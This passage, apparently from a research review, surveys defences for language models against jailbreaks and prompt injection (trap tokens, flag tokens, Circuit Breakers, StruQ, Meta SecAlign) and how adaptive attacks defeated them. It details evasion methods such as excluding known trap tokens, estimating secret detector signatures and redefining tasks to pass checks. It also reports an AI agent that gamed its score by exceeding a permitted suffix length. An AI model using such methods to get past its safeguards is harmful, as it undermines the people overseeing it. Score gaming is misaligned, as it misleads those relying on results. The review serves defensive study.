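A flag's miss rate depends on the attack. Suppose a flag misses 5 per cent of harmful answers in ordinary tests, and an attack obtains a harmful answer in 60 per cent of attempts. If the attack does not affect the flag, it obtains an unflagged harmful answer in 3 per cent of attempts. If it also raises the miss rate to 50 per cent, it does so in 30 per cent of attempts.

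The answer and the flag are likely to be somewhat correlated because one network produces both. The most direct evidence comes from removing the refusal direction, which targets refusals but also defeated the flag on Mistral and Phi-3.5. The flag seems to have depended on some of the same mechanisms as refusal in those two models, but on something else in Llama, where it kept firing.

A flag token could depend on the model recognising harm. *LLMs encode harmfulness and refusal separately* used a task where a model could answer only "No" or "Certainly", and where recognising harm and refusing led to opposite answers. Steering the model towards harmfulness produced "Certainly", while steering it towards refusal did not. A flag tied to recognising harm could therefore still appear after an attack has suppressed refusal.

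Zhang, Estornell and colleagues saw a similar split in a DeepSeek model. Inserting the template tokens often failed to make the model refuse, but the linear probe still identified nearly all the harmful answers from its hidden states.

How far this protects a flag depends on how the attack works. After a prefill, the model can still recognise the harm, and that recognition can trigger a flag. An attack that disguises the request may also prevent the recognition. SafeProbing's results fit this distinction. On both models, it was least successful against PAIR and ReNeLLM, which reword a request or hide it inside another task. On Qwen, it stopped 90.6 per cent of PAIR's attacks and 87.9 per cent of ReNeLLM's, compared with at least 95.6 per cent for each of the other five methods. These gaps are small, and the attacks also differ in other ways.

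Zhao and colleagues use a second copy of the model for the check, which makes the two failures only slightly more independent. The copy has nearly the same weights and receives the attacker's prompt along with the answer, so a suffix that disturbs one copy may disturb the other. A separate classifier given only the answer would at least not receive the suffix.

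## Traps trained into a model to catch the attacker's search

A trap interferes with the attacker's search, whereas the defences described so far respond only to the input the search finds. The defender trains a weakness into the model that is easier to find than its natural ones, so that an automated search either stalls there or ends in an input with a recognisable mark.

### Traps in image classifiers

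In *Gotta Catch 'Em All* (2019), Shan, Wenger and colleagues built traps of this kind into image classifiers. They gave each category its own faint pattern of five small squares of random noise, and trained the classifier to put any picture containing that pattern into that category. An attacker who wants the classifier to mistake a truck for a dog looks for a small change to the picture that causes this mistake, and the trap for "dog" makes such a change easy to find.

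To recognise a trapped attack, the researchers recorded the classifier's activations on many pictures containing the pattern and averaged them into a "signature". A detector compares each new picture's activations with the signature by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. The detector flags the picture if the similarity exceeds a threshold.

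With a trap for every category, the detector caught at least 94 per cent of the pictures made by six standard attacks, at a false positive rate of 5 per cent. The classifier's accuracy on ordinary pictures fell by at most about one percentage point. Without the detector, nearly all the attacks succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time. Shan and colleagues also proved that inputs resembling the trap will fool the classifier, but they acknowledge that this doesn't prove every successful attack will resemble the trap.

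They assumed an attacker who has the classifier's weights but doesn't have the detector or know the signature. Carlini (2020), in *A Partial Break of the Honeypots Defense to Catch Adversarial Attacks*, tested the defence with and without that knowledge, and broke its basic version in both cases in about two and a half hours.

When the attacker knew the signature, Carlini first used a score that rewarded misclassification and penalised similarity to the signature. A penalty weight of 5 was too small and 10 was too large, but 8 worked. The designers had tried the same formula without success, and Carlini could not explain the difference. A better version worked on one goal at a time. While the classifier was still right, each step pushed it towards a wrong answer, leaving out any part of the change that would make detection more likely. Once the classifier was wrong, each step only reduced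 the similarity. The detector then caught none of the attacks at a false positive rate of 10 per cent.

An attacker who doesn't know the signature can estimate it. Carlini did this by running an ordinary attack on many pictures and averaging the resulting activations. This works because the defence relies on making ordinary attacks resemble the trap.

Shan and colleagues worked with Carlini on these tests and amended the defence before publishing it at a conference in 2020. The new detector compares only a random 5 per cent of the activations and can change the selection at any time. On handwritten digits, this reduced the success rate of the attacker who knew the signature from nearly 90 to 40 per cent. Adding more traps per category helped only slightly.

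Bryniarski, Hingun and colleagues (2021) also broke the amended defence. In *Evading Adversarial Example Detection Defenses with Orthogonal Projected Gradient Descent*, they extended the one-goal-at-a-time search and applied it to four detectors, including the honeypot defence, which they describe as including the random selection. Its designers had reported a 2 per cent success rate for attacks on small colour pictures, but the new search succeeded every time at a false positive rate of 5 per cent. The designers confirmed that the pictures evaded their detector.

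### Trap words in text classifiers

Le, Park and Lee (2020) adapted the idea in *A Sweet Rabbit Hole by DARCY* to programs that classify text, for example by labelling film reviews positive or negative. They wanted to catch an attack that searches for one short phrase that changes the classification of almost any text. They chose trap words for each category, trained the classifier to respond strongly to them, and trained a second network to detect that response.

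This defence, DARCY, did well against attackers who had to guess at the detector. Some built their own copy of the detector from triggers they had found, which reduced detection to nearly zero when each category had one trap word. With ten or more trap words per category, DARCY still caught over 98 per cent of these attacks. When attackers had the real detector and included it in their search, detection fell sharply regardless of the number of trap words.

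In *Bypassing DARCY Defense*, Peng, He and colleagues (2024) searched for phrases that change the classification while keeping the detector's output close to its output on harmless text. On one type of classifier with five trap words per category, the detection rate fell from at least 99.5 per cent to between 1.7 and 9.2 per cent, depending on the dataset. Adding more traps did not solve the problem, because 50 of them reduced that classifier's accuracy by about 35 per cent.

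### How Snare builds its traps

Snare, the defence by Du and colleagues, extends the use of trap tokens to chat models and the search for adversarial suffixes. It uses 100 tokens that are rare in ordinary text. Rarity depends on how the model divides text into tokens. In two of the three models tested, "String" with and without a preceding space are separate tokens, and the version without the space is much rarer in ordinary prose.

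Training starts from a harmful request and a random suffix S. Replacing one token of S with a trap token gives a second suffix, S′. In the table, L is the behaviour loss for the harmful answer, and N is the corresponding loss for a harmless answer that isn't phrased as a refusal. The gradient g estimates how inserting a token would change L, so an attacker prefers tokens with a low g.

| Part of the training loss | Formula | Purpose |
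|---|---|---|
| Attraction | max(0, L(S′) − L(S) + 0.42) | Make a suffix with a trap token look better to the attacker than the same suffix without one |
| Gradient | max(0, g(best trap token) − g(best other token) + 0.19) | Make a gradient search choose trap tokens |
| Safety | max(0, 2.0 − L(S′)) | Keep the harmful answer unlikely even after a trap token |
| Early stop | max(0, N(S′) − L(S′) + 0.95) | Make a harmless answer without a refusal more likely than the harmful one |

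A fifth part is ordinary training on harmless instructions, which preserves the model's abilities.

The attraction and safety goals conflict because attraction requires a trap token to lower the loss, while safety limits how far the loss can fall. If a random suffix has a loss of 3.0, a trap token can meet both goals by bringing the loss down to between 2.0 and 2.58. If the random suffix already has a loss of 2.2, attraction requires 1.78 or less but safety still requires at least 2.0, so training has to compromise. The two goals are therefore most compatible while the search is still far from success.

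The early-stop part works against attackers who count any answer without a refusal as a success. AutoDAN counts successes this way, and with Snare at least 96 per cent of the successes it reported on each model were false. *Proactive defense against LLM Jailbreak* (2025) proposes a related decoy, in which a separate defending model writes harmless text, for instance in Morse code, that looks like a successful attack. Either decoy ends the search only if the attacker's program can't distinguish a harmless answer from a harmful one.

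Finally, a program computes a tracing score, the share of a prompt's tokens that are trap tokens. Du and colleagues set the threshold at the 80th percentile of scores on harmless text, which was zero, so a prompt counts as traced if it contains even one trap token. Raising the threshold to 3 per cent would have cut the share of successful attacks traced from 87.90 to 4.03 per cent.

### How often the traps worked

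Du and colleagues tested Snare on Qwen 2.5 7B, Llama 3 8B and Vicuna 13B. They ran five suffix attacks on each model with 100 harmful requests, 1,500 attempts in all. The attacks were GCG; AutoDAN; Probe, a faster version of GCG that uses a small model to discard weak candidates; Transfer, which looks for suffixes that also work on other models; and JSAA, a local search that stops at its first success. GPT-4o scored each answer from 1 to 5, and only a 5 counted as harmful. An answer that partly complied and included prohibited content scored 4, so it counted as a failed attack.

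By the paper's main measure, the average attack success rate fell from 0.53 without a defence to 0.01 with Snare. That measure excludes traced attacks, so the table also gives the raw rates.

| Attack | Harmful answers without Snare (%) | Harmful answers with Snare (%) | Of these, traced | Harmful and untraced (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 35.3 | 3.0 | 4 of 9 | 1.7 |
| AutoDAN | 46.3 | 1.3 | 3 of 4 | 0.3 |
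| Probe | 30.3 | 1.7 | 1 of 5 | 1.3 |
| Transfer | 69.3 | 30.3 | 91 of 91 | 0.0 |
| JSAA | 85.3 | 5.0 | 10 of 15 | 1.7 |
| All | 53.3 | 8.3 | 109 of 124 | 1.0 |

Most of the improvement doesn't depend on tracing, since harmful answers fell from 53.3 to 8.3 per cent. The tracing rate of 87.90 per cent comes largely from the transfer attack, which produced 91 of the 124 harmful answers and had a trap token in all its prompts. For the other four attacks together, the program traced 18 of 33 harmful answers, or about 55 per cent.

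Du and colleagues compared Snare with twelve other defences. The best of those that didn't use a separate guard model, Gradient Cuff, had an average attack success rate of 10 per cent, close to Snare's raw rate. Guard models such as WildGuard and GuardReasoner lowered the rate to 0 to 1 per cent without relying on traces, but they added 2 to 12 seconds per request and needed at least 15 gigabytes of memory. Snare added almost no delay and about 16 megabytes.

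### Attackers who know the trap tokens

The adaptive tests used only GCG on Qwen. In the most direct one, the attacker knew some or all of the trap tokens and excluded them from the search. The share of final prompts containing a trap token fell from 28 per cent when the attacker knew a fifth of the tokens to 1 per cent when the attacker knew them all. But none of the attacks produced an untraced harmful answer.

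A second attacker kept the trap tokens in the search but added a penalty for using them. The penalty reduced the share of prompts containing a trap token from 20 to 14 per cent, but the attacker again got no untraced harmful answer. Excluding the tokens is simpler and worked much better.

These results are weaker than they look, because GCG had no untraced successes on the defended Qwen even before it was adapted. It was also one of the weaker attacks on the undefended model, succeeding 28 per cent of the time, compared with 89 per cent for Transfer and 94 per cent for JSAA. On Vicuna, GCG obtained untraced harmful answers for 5 per cent of requests. A more demanding test would have adapted Transfer or JSAA, or run the adapted GCG on Vicuna.

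Tests with parts of the training loss removed point to the same problem. GCG's untraced success on Qwen was still zero when the attraction and gradient parts, which are supposed to draw the search into the trap, were both removed. It was also zero when the safety and early-stop parts were both removed. If either half of the defence can stop the attack without the other, the attack is too weak to show which parts matter.

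The search was also small. GCG ran for 500 steps and tried 64 candidates at each, or 32,000 per request, an eighth of the default that Beyer and colleagues give. Du and colleagues also let an attacker who knew all the trap tokens run for up to 4,000 steps, but at 64 candidates per step this only matches the default. The attacker's average loss was 1.190 after 1,000 steps, 1.070 after 2,000 and 0.952 after 4,000. It fell by about 0.12 with each doubling and had not levelled off, so a longer search might have lowered it further.

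Du and colleagues describe the defended model's loss surface as rugged and take the search's erratic path across it as a sign that the defence works. But a search can stall even when successful attacks exist, as it did on the image defences that Athalye and colleagues broke. Successful suffixes exist here too, since Transfer found one for 30 per cent of requests.

An attacker could also avoid the traps by searching on the original model, which has none. Suffixes that the Transfer attack found on each original model had a success rate of zero on the defended version. Trap tokens would be rare in such suffixes, so the attacks probably failed to produce harmful answers. Shan and colleagues saw something similar with images, where attacks made on the original classifier succeeded at most 3 per cent of the time on the version with traps. Their defence still failed against an attacker who searched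 on the trapped version and steered away from the signature.

### Whether the tokens must stay secret

Snare seems to stop harmful answers even if its token list isn't secret, at least against GCG on Qwen. But the list must be secret for Snare to trace those answers, because an attacker who knows the tokens can leave them out.

The list would count as a key under Kerckhoffs's principle only if it were easy to replace and hard to work out. Replacing it means retraining the weights that Snare adds, which amount to at most about 0.1 per cent of the model. A provider could do this, but it wouldn't change copies of the model that people have already downloaded.

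Keeping attackers from working out the list of trap tokens would be harder. Someone with the weights could run many searches and look for rare tokens that keep recurring, much as Carlini averaged ordinary attacks to estimate the signature. The gradient part of the training also makes trap tokens stand out to anyone who computes the gradient. If the provider blocks traced prompts, even an attacker limited to queries could compare blocked and unblocked prompts to find which tokens triggered the block.

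The raw rate of 8.3 per cent is therefore a better estimate than 1 per cent of what an informed attacker could achieve with these five attacks. The true figure depends mainly on whether the 91 successful prompts from the Transfer attack would work without the trap tokens, which Du and colleagues did not test. If they would work equally well with other tokens instead, the attack's untraced success rate would rise from zero to 30 per cent. If they work only with the trap tokens, excluding those tokens would stop the attack.

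### False traces and attacks in ordinary language

With a threshold of zero, a single trap token in a harmless prompt produces a false trace. On the three collections of questions and everyday text that Du and colleagues tried, this was rare for Qwen and Llama but happened with about 5 per cent of inputs for Vicuna. For Vicuna, the program searches for character strings instead of exact tokens, so it also finds accidental matches.

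None of the three collections consists of program code. "String" without a space before it is rare in prose but common in code, where it often follows a bracket or starts a line. If the list contains many such tokens, programmers could trigger far more false traces than these figures indicate.

The training also lowered scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, from 71.8 to 70.2 per cent for Qwen, from 64.7 to 64.0 for Llama and from 54.6 to 50.4 for Vicuna. Du and colleagues don't report how often the defended models refuse harmless requests that sound dangerous.

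The traps have little chance of catching attacks written in ordinary language, because these attacks don't build a free-form suffix token by token. Du and colleagues therefore left tracing out of these tests and counted every harmful answer as a successful attack. The average success rate across the three models fell from 38 to 4 per cent for handwritten jailbreak prompts, from 41 to 8 per cent for DrAttack, which splits a request into parts and rewords it, and from 17 to 6 per cent for PAIR.

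Since these attacks don't search for suffixes, the improvement probably comes from the parts of the training that make harmful answers less likely. The average success rate with Snare remained highest on Qwen, the model used for all the adaptive tests, at about 10 per cent. On Qwen, DrAttack still succeeded on 21 per cent of requests. PAIR's success rate fell from 14 to 10 per cent, but it ran only three parallel conversations of three rounds each.

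## Published defences retested by stronger attackers

Most tests of reset tokens, red flag tokens and Snare were run by their designers. Outside attackers have also tested several older defences, and their results often differ sharply from the designers' own.

### A rule with a perfect definition

A defence can fail because it relies on a poor definition of harm or because it enforces a good definition badly. Kim and colleagues designed the purple test to isolate failures of enforcement. An output breaks their rule if and only if it contains the word "purple", so no failure can be due to a poor definition.

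Researchers had ChatGPT write 3,552 questions that invite a particular word, and trained three models with 7 billion parameters to prefer answers without it. A white-box attacker then used GCG to find suffixes to add to the questions. With these suffixes, the trained models avoided the word at most 3.5 per cent of the time. A larger training set did not solve the problem.

The researchers next tried adversarial training, which adds attacks to the training data. They trained each model further with ten suffixes and tested it on new ones. The table gives the percentage of answers without "purple".

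| Test | Llama | Vicuna | Llama 2 Chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary questions, before any training | 11.6 | 10.9 | 15.1 |
| Ordinary questions, after the first training | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| After adversarial training, new suffixes made on the earlier model | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| After adversarial training, new suffixes made on the retrained model | 8.7 | 0.0 | 7.7 |

A tester who stopped at the third row would have reported a perfect defence. The suffixes in that row were new to the retrained model, but they came from a search against the model before it was retrained.

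Training did make the attack harder. On the original Llama model, GCG needed a 20-token suffix and 100 steps. After the first training, it needed at least 100 tokens and more than 500 steps, and after adversarial training, it needed 300 tokens and 2,300 steps.

Kim and colleagues also broke three defences that process the question before the model reads it, and only a filter on the output withstood their attacks. One of the three had ChatGPT paraphrase each question, which stopped nearly all ordinary GCG suffixes but failed once the attack took the paraphrasing into account.

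The purple test makes defence harder because the attacker needs only a single word, whereas a harmful answer usually has to be long and coherent to be useful. But it also makes defence easier, because no real definition of harm is as clear.

### Circuit Breakers

Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, tried to avoid the problem of unfamiliar inputs by targeting the model's internal activations as it writes. An attacker can ask for a harmful answer in countless ways, but they reasoned that the activations behind the answer should not depend on how the attacker obtained it. Circuit Breakers trains the model so that those activations no longer produce a useful answer.

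The training uses one collection of harmful text and one of harmless text, with a separate loss for each:

harmful text: max(0, cos(h, h₀))

harmless text: ‖h − h₀‖

Here h stands for the activations of the model being trained, and h₀ for those of the original model on the same text. The first loss reaches zero when h and h₀ are at right angles, so harmful text no longer produces activations similar to the original ones. The second loss keeps the activations on harmless text close to the original ones. Training starts with all the weight on the first loss and ends with equal weight on both. When the trained model begins a harmful answer, it should switch to a refusal or incoherent text.

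Llama 3 already refused most harmful requests, which made it hard to produce the activations that the training was meant to change. Zou and colleagues therefore removed the requests from the harmful examples, leaving only the answers. The intervention can then activate in the middle of an answer, like a reset token, but it produces no token that software could monitor.

On HarmBench, a standard collection of harmful requests, the average attack success rate for Llama 3 8B fell from 38.1 to 3.8 per cent. The success rate of GCG fell from 44.5 to 2.5 per cent, and that of prefilling from 84.9 to 3.3 per cent. The model's scores on general tests of ability barely dropped. The average covers ten conditions, including one with no attack. The most successful attack, which optimised the input embeddings, still worked 9.6 per cent of the time. If all ten conditions used the same requests, the share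 of requests that succeeded under at least one condition was between 9.6 and 38.4 per cent.

Attacks that can set the input vectors freely normally succeed almost every time, so the low success rate for embedding attacks suggested that the search wasn't working. Leo Schwinn and Simon Geisler retested the defence with embedding attacks in 2024. Geisler and colleagues later described their own results with ordinary tokens as consistent with that retest.

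Confirm Labs published *Breaking Circuit Breakers* a few days after the models were released in 2024. It reports that the defence raised refusals from 4 to 38.5 per cent on a set of harmless requests that sound dangerous. The rate for everyday use would be much lower, but the result suggests that some of the added safety came from refusing more. Confirm Labs also got past the defence by searching for prompts that made the model begin its answer with a different opening, though it tested this on very little data. An attack guided by the model's activations got past the defence more easily.

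The defence still looked strong against generic attacks. *AmpleGCG-Plus* (2024) attacked a version of Llama 2 protected by circuit breakers, using a model that writes adversarial suffixes. With 200 suffixes per request, the attack succeeded on none of the 100 requests in one set and 10 of the 520 in another.

Geisler and colleagues modified GCG to sample the model's answers during the search, have a judge score them for harm, and make the more harmful ones more likely, instead of aiming for one agreeable opening. With the same number of steps and the same suffix length, success against Circuit Breakers rose from 2 to 23 per cent. It reached 50 per cent when the search started from harmful answers that the undefended model had given, but this test included only requests on which ordinary GCG had already succeeded against the undefended model.

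The defended model often began to stutter late in these answers. This looks like an intervention that starts after the model has already written the harmful content.

The defence also often failed in conversations with several turns. *A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks* (2025) used an automated attack that approaches its goal gradually, over at most ten turns. It ran the attack 20 times for each of ten goals, and 54.2 per cent of the runs succeeded, only slightly fewer than on the original Llama 3. Nasr and colleagues trained an attacking model by reinforcement learning and succeeded on all the HarmBench requests they tried.

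The defence stayed the same during this period, but its measured failure rate rose from under 4 per cent to 100 per cent because the attacks improved.

### Training models to ignore hidden instructions

StruQ and Meta SecAlign defend against prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in the data that an honest user's model reads. *StruQ* (Chen, Piet and colleagues, 2024) compares this attack to an old weakness of the telephone network. Payphones signalled the end of a call with a tone on the same line that carried the voice, so a caller who whistled that tone into the handset could make free calls. Phone companies fixed this by moving the signals to a separate channel.

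StruQ separates a language model's instructions from its data. Software puts them in two sections divided by reserved tokens and deletes any imitation of those tokens from the data. The researchers then fine-tune the model on examples in which the data contains extra instructions and the correct response ignores them. This separation is weaker than physically separate channels would be, because both sections still enter the same network, which has only learned to treat them differently.

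Chen, Piet and colleagues, who designed StruQ, found that it kept the success rate of every handwritten attack on Llama below 2 per cent. It reduced TAP's success rate from 97 to 9 per cent and GCG's from 97 to 58 per cent. They concluded that StruQ was not yet fully secure.

Chen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues (2025), in *Meta-SecAlign*, train the model on pairs of answers. In one example, the user asks for a recipe for a given dish, and the data reads "Omelette" followed by a question about the origins of yoga. The preferred answer is a recipe and the rejected answer is about yoga. Training minimises

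L = −log σ( β log[P(y⁺) / P₀(y⁺)] − β log[P(y⁻) / P₀(y⁻)] )

where y⁺ is the preferred answer, y⁻ the rejected one, P the model in training and P₀ the original model. The function σ turns any number into a value between 0 and 1, and β sets how strongly the loss responds to changes from the original model. The loss falls as the model comes to favour the recipe over the yoga answer more than it did before training.

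When the planted instruction always came last, the model learned to ignore whatever instruction came last, including the user's own. It completed only 15.5 per cent of the tasks in AgentDojo, a benchmark in which an AI agent handles tasks such as email and travel bookings. Putting about half of the planted instructions at the start of the data raised this to 84.5 per cent.

The benchmark's fixed attacks succeeded 14.7 per cent of the time on the original Llama 3.3 70B and 1.9 per cent on Meta SecAlign, which its designers presented as a first step rather than a solution.

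Nasr and colleagues' reinforcement-learning attack on StruQ made the model output a chosen phrase in every case they tested. The attack usually used text that imitated instructions from the system. Their search method succeeded against Meta SecAlign in 96 per cent of 80 AgentDojo scenarios.

The headline rise in attack success against Meta SecAlign, from 2 to 96 per cent, compares results from two different sets of tasks. On the 80 scenarios that Nasr and colleagues used, the fixed attack succeeded 5 per cent of the time and the search 96 per cent. Against the same Llama model without the special training, the rates were 35 and 100 per cent. The training therefore reduced the fixed attack's success rate by 30 percentage points and the search's by only 4.

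### Twelve defences against four kinds of attack

Nasr and colleagues tested twelve defences, choosing for each the kind of attack they thought most likely to work. The table gives the success rates of the automated attacks. The search attacks targeted defended versions of Gemini 2.5 Pro, except for the attack on Meta SecAlign, which is itself a model.

| Defence | What it does | Trained into the model? | Attack | Success (%) |
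|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks the trusted text | No | Search, people | 99 |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after the data | No | Search, people | 95 |
| RPO | Adds a prompt optimised to prevent harm | No | Reinforcement learning, gradients | 98 and 96 |
| Circuit Breakers | Disrupts activations on harmful text | Yes | Reinforcement learning | 100 |
| StruQ | Separates instructions from data | Yes | Reinforcement learning | 100 |
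| Meta SecAlign | Prefers answers to the trusted request | Yes | Search, people | 96 |
| Protect AI | Classifies inputs | No | Search, people | 90 |
| PromptGuard | Classifies inputs | No | Search, people | 94 |
| PIGuard | Classifies inputs | No | Search, people | 71 |
| Model Armor | Google's commercial filter | No | Search, people | 90 |
| Data Sentinel | Tests the data with a secret key | No, uses a second trained model | Reinforcement learning | All bypassed |
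| MELON | Runs the agent a second time | No | Search, people | 89 |

Only three of the twelve defences are learned interventions in the model that writes the answer. None of the three is a reset or red flag token, though Circuit Breakers is the closest because it is meant to interrupt an answer that has already begun. They also don't produce a separate event, as a reset does. A success rate of 100 per cent therefore doesn't show whether the attack kept the intervention from firing or obtained the harmful answer in spite of it.

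Data Sentinel and MELON rely on keeping information secret from the attacker. Data Sentinel tests whether a second model can still repeat a secret key. An attacker can pass this test without knowing the key, as long as the second model can still repeat it. Nasr and colleagues did so with text that redefined the user's task instead of openly replacing it. The main model then performed the attacker's task with over 80 per cent accuracy, about as well as with no defence.

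MELON runs the agent once normally and once with the user's request replaced by an instruction to summarise what the tools returned. If the agent takes the same action in both runs, the action probably came from the data rather than the user. On Llama 3.3 70B, the search succeeded against MELON 76 per cent of the time without using any knowledge of the defence, because some of its texts happened to work only in the normal run. An attacker who knew the design, including the secret replacement instruction, looked for such texts deliberately and succeeded 95 per cent of the time.

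Even when the filters failed to stop attacks, they reduced the number of tasks the agent completed. Gemini 2.5 Pro completed 74 per cent of AgentDojo tasks with no defence, 59 per cent with Model Armor and 39 per cent with either Protect AI or PIGuard. PIGuard was the most resistant of the four filters, but it cut completed tasks by almost half. It would need a looser setting in practice, and might then resist less.

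The underlying model sometimes mattered more than the defence. The search attack succeeded against undefended GPT-5 Mini in 75 per cent of scenarios, a lower rate than it achieved against Gemini with six of the seven defences tested on it. Nasr and colleagues expected that a larger search budget would break GPT-5 Mini too.

The human competition produced 265 successful attacks on Spotlighting, 178 on Prompt Sandwiching and 69 on MELON. On the 29 scenarios that both people and the search attempted, at least one person succeeded every time and the search succeeded in 69 per cent, but this compares many people with a single run of the search. Three people tried all 29 scenarios. The best of them succeeded in 75 per cent, and the other two had lower success rates than the search.

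### Attacks designed by AI agents

People still had to adapt each of these attacks to its target. *Claudini* (2026) gave part of the work to AI agents. The agents, mainly Claude Opus 4.6, received more than 30 published white-box attack methods and a program that scored new ones under a fixed computing budget. They wrote, tested and revised attack algorithms in a loop without human help.

The best agent-written algorithm forced the 70-billion-parameter Meta SecAlign to output a chosen word on all 50 test instructions, compared with 82 per cent for the strongest existing method after automated tuning. On the 8-billion-parameter version, the best one reached 92 per cent. The agents had developed these algorithms on three unrelated models, with random strings of tokens as the target, so the algorithms did not rely on knowledge of how Meta SecAlign works. The result suggests that gradient attacks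 on text, which Nasr and colleagues passed over for other methods because they were weak, are weak partly because their algorithms are poor.

A second test targeted GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B, an OpenAI model that classifies messages as safe or unsafe. On 40 requests related to chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear harm, the best new algorithm got the model to label 80 per cent as safe, compared with 47.5 per cent for the best existing method.

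Most of the progress came from combining and tuning known methods. One run also gamed its score, for instance by exceeding the permitted suffix length, which lowered the loss in development but did not help on new requests. *Claudini* proposes that a new defence should at least survive attacks of this kind. But these attacks all require the model's weights, so they can't test a defence that is available only through a company's interface.

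Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, had agents write the attacks. Sixteen agents in eight teams shared notes and their best attempts, with at most 320 queries per scenario. In each of 100 scenarios, they tried to make the model take an action unrelated to the user's request, such as logging a health reading during a tutoring booking. Because the action was harmless, the model had to ignore the planted instruction without relying on signs of danger.

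The results depended heavily on the attacker. Google's Gemini 4 Argon resisted in every scenario when the attacking agents ran on any of three weaker Gemini models with 150 queries. When the agents ran on Gemini 4 Argon itself, the defending Argon model resisted in 87 per cent of scenarios after 150 queries and 66 per cent after the full budget. Gemini 3.8 Flash resisted in 34 per cent after 150 queries and 10 per cent after the full budget. The open-weight models Kimi K3, GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash each resisted in 1 per cent after the full budget. Kurakin and colleagues switched off Google's external protections, so these figures measure only the models' own resistance.

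A developer who had tested Gemini 4 Argon only with the weaker attack programs would have concluded that it was immune. Human attackers in a public competition had also almost always failed against it, so neither kind of test adequately showed that it was vulnerable.

### Defences that report surviving adaptive attacks

Designers have begun to run tougher tests themselves. RETA, a defence from *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026), trains a model on varied successful attacks. With RETA, the most effective of six adaptive black-box attacks succeeded 7.5 per cent of the time on a Qwen model and 5 per cent on a Llama model. Successful attacks on the Qwen model took a median of 19 rounds, compared with 11 for Meta SecAlign.

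*Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (2025) trains an attacking model and a defending model against each other. The defender resisted PAIR, TAP and GCG better than the comparison models did, but its advantage was smaller against GCG, whose suffixes don't resemble the readable prompts the attacking model writes. *Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training* (2026) uses a test closer to that of Nasr and colleagues, training a new attacker by reinforcement learning against each defended model.

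These results come from the designers themselves, as did the 2 per cent for Meta SecAlign. A median of 19 rounds is also few for an attacker who can run hundreds.

Other candidate defences run outside the model that writes the answer. *WARD* (2026) describes a separate guard model for web agents, trained over several cycles against an attacker that adapts to it, and reports that the guard still catches nearly all attacks. *AttriGuard* (2026) checks whether each action an agent proposes stems from the user's request or from untrusted text. Its designers ran an adaptive attack on 61 AgentDojo scenarios with 200 queries each, then raised the limit to 500 in tests on Gemini 2.5. The larger budget helped against older defences but not against AttriGuard. This is better evidence than a low attack success rate at one budget because it shows that the attack had stopped improving, though a different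 attack might do better.

The defence that most clearly survived retesting was ordinary code that checked each response before the user saw it. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) hid secrets in a model's instructions and had an adaptive attacker try to extract them under nine defence configurations. Every configuration that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed, while the code leaked nothing in 15,000 attacks. Like the filter for "purple", the code had an exact definition of what to keep out of the response.

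Some agent designs fix the plan of action before the model reads any untrusted data, so they can't do tasks where the next step depends on what the data contains. Nasr and colleagues left these designs out of their tests because planted text could not change the plan in most of their scenarios, so the attack was bound to fail. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (June 2026) set out a protocol for attacking defences that control an agent's actions, and described these defences' resistance to a strong, optimised attacker as still unknown.

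### Cost and comparability

A defence can make an attacker work harder even when the attack's success rate is near 100 per cent. In the AgentDojo tests, the search needed a median of 14 queries to break the ordinary Llama 3.3 70B, 37 to break Meta SecAlign, and 93 to break Meta SecAlign combined with PIGuard. It succeeded 64 per cent of the time against that combination. These medians leave out the scenarios where the search failed after 800 queries, so they understate how many queries the stronger defences require. Even so, most attackers could run 93 automated queries.

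Nasr and colleagues report query counts for the AgentDojo tests but not for the reinforcement-learning attacks on Circuit Breakers and StruQ, which also required training the attacking model. They did not set out to measure the resources an attack requires.

Nasr and colleagues stress that the figures for different defences don't form a ranking. An attack succeeded if it produced a harmful answer against Circuit Breakers, a chosen phrase against StruQ, or an unauthorised action against Meta SecAlign. Each defence was also tested only against the attacks selected for it. PIGuard held out better than StruQ, but the difference may reflect the task or the attack as much as the defence.

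Results from the human competition are even harder to compare. In one scenario, 9.3 per cent of people's attacks on Gemini 2.5 Flash succeeded without PromptGuard and 23.8 per cent succeeded with it. The filter is unlikely to have helped the attackers. Different people may have attacked the two versions, or the same people may have tried harder against one, and each defence was tested with only one pair of tasks.

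A single model can also appear much more robust on one benchmark than on another. Kurakin and colleagues' attackers broke Gemini 3.6 Flash in 97 per cent of the team's own scenarios within 150 queries. A variant of the attack broke it in 6 of the 80 AgentDojo scenarios, or 7.5 per cent. The AgentDojo test used a different attacking model, allowed only 25 queries, left Google's external protections on and planted openly malicious tasks. Any of these differences could account for much of the gap.

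Repeating an old test on a new model would settle some of these questions, but researchers often can't. Kurakin and colleagues found that most teams withhold their attack code or attacking models for fear of misuse. The one reproducible open-source attack they identified broke 2 of the 80 scenarios.

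## Whether suppressing the intervention spoils the attack

An attacker who stops an intervention from firing still needs the model to give the harmful answer. The designers of several recent defences argue that any change that suppresses the defence also stops the request from getting that answer. If they are right, knowing how a defence works gives an attacker little advantage.

### The argument and its weakest step

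The argument has four steps:

1. To give a harmful answer, a model has to represent what is harmful about the request.
2. The intervention fires in response to that representation.
3. An input that keeps the intervention from firing must therefore remove the representation.
4. Without the representation, the model can't give the harmful answer.

Suppose a model resets whenever its activations represent the colour purple. The model needs that representation to answer "purple" when asked what red and blue make. An input that removed it would prevent the reset, but the model would then give some other answer.

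The third step is the weakest. An intervention responds to a number the network computes from its activations, such as a token's logit, and some inputs may lower that number but leave the representation intact. For example, the purple model's reset might also depend on how closely a question resembles the training questions, so an oddly phrased question could get the model to say the word without a reset.

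This objection doesn't rule out a weaker version of the argument. The number and the meaning may overlap so much that few inputs separate them, and an attacker would then have to search much longer to find one. Experiments are needed to determine how much they overlap.

### Evidence that the signal outlasts the refusal

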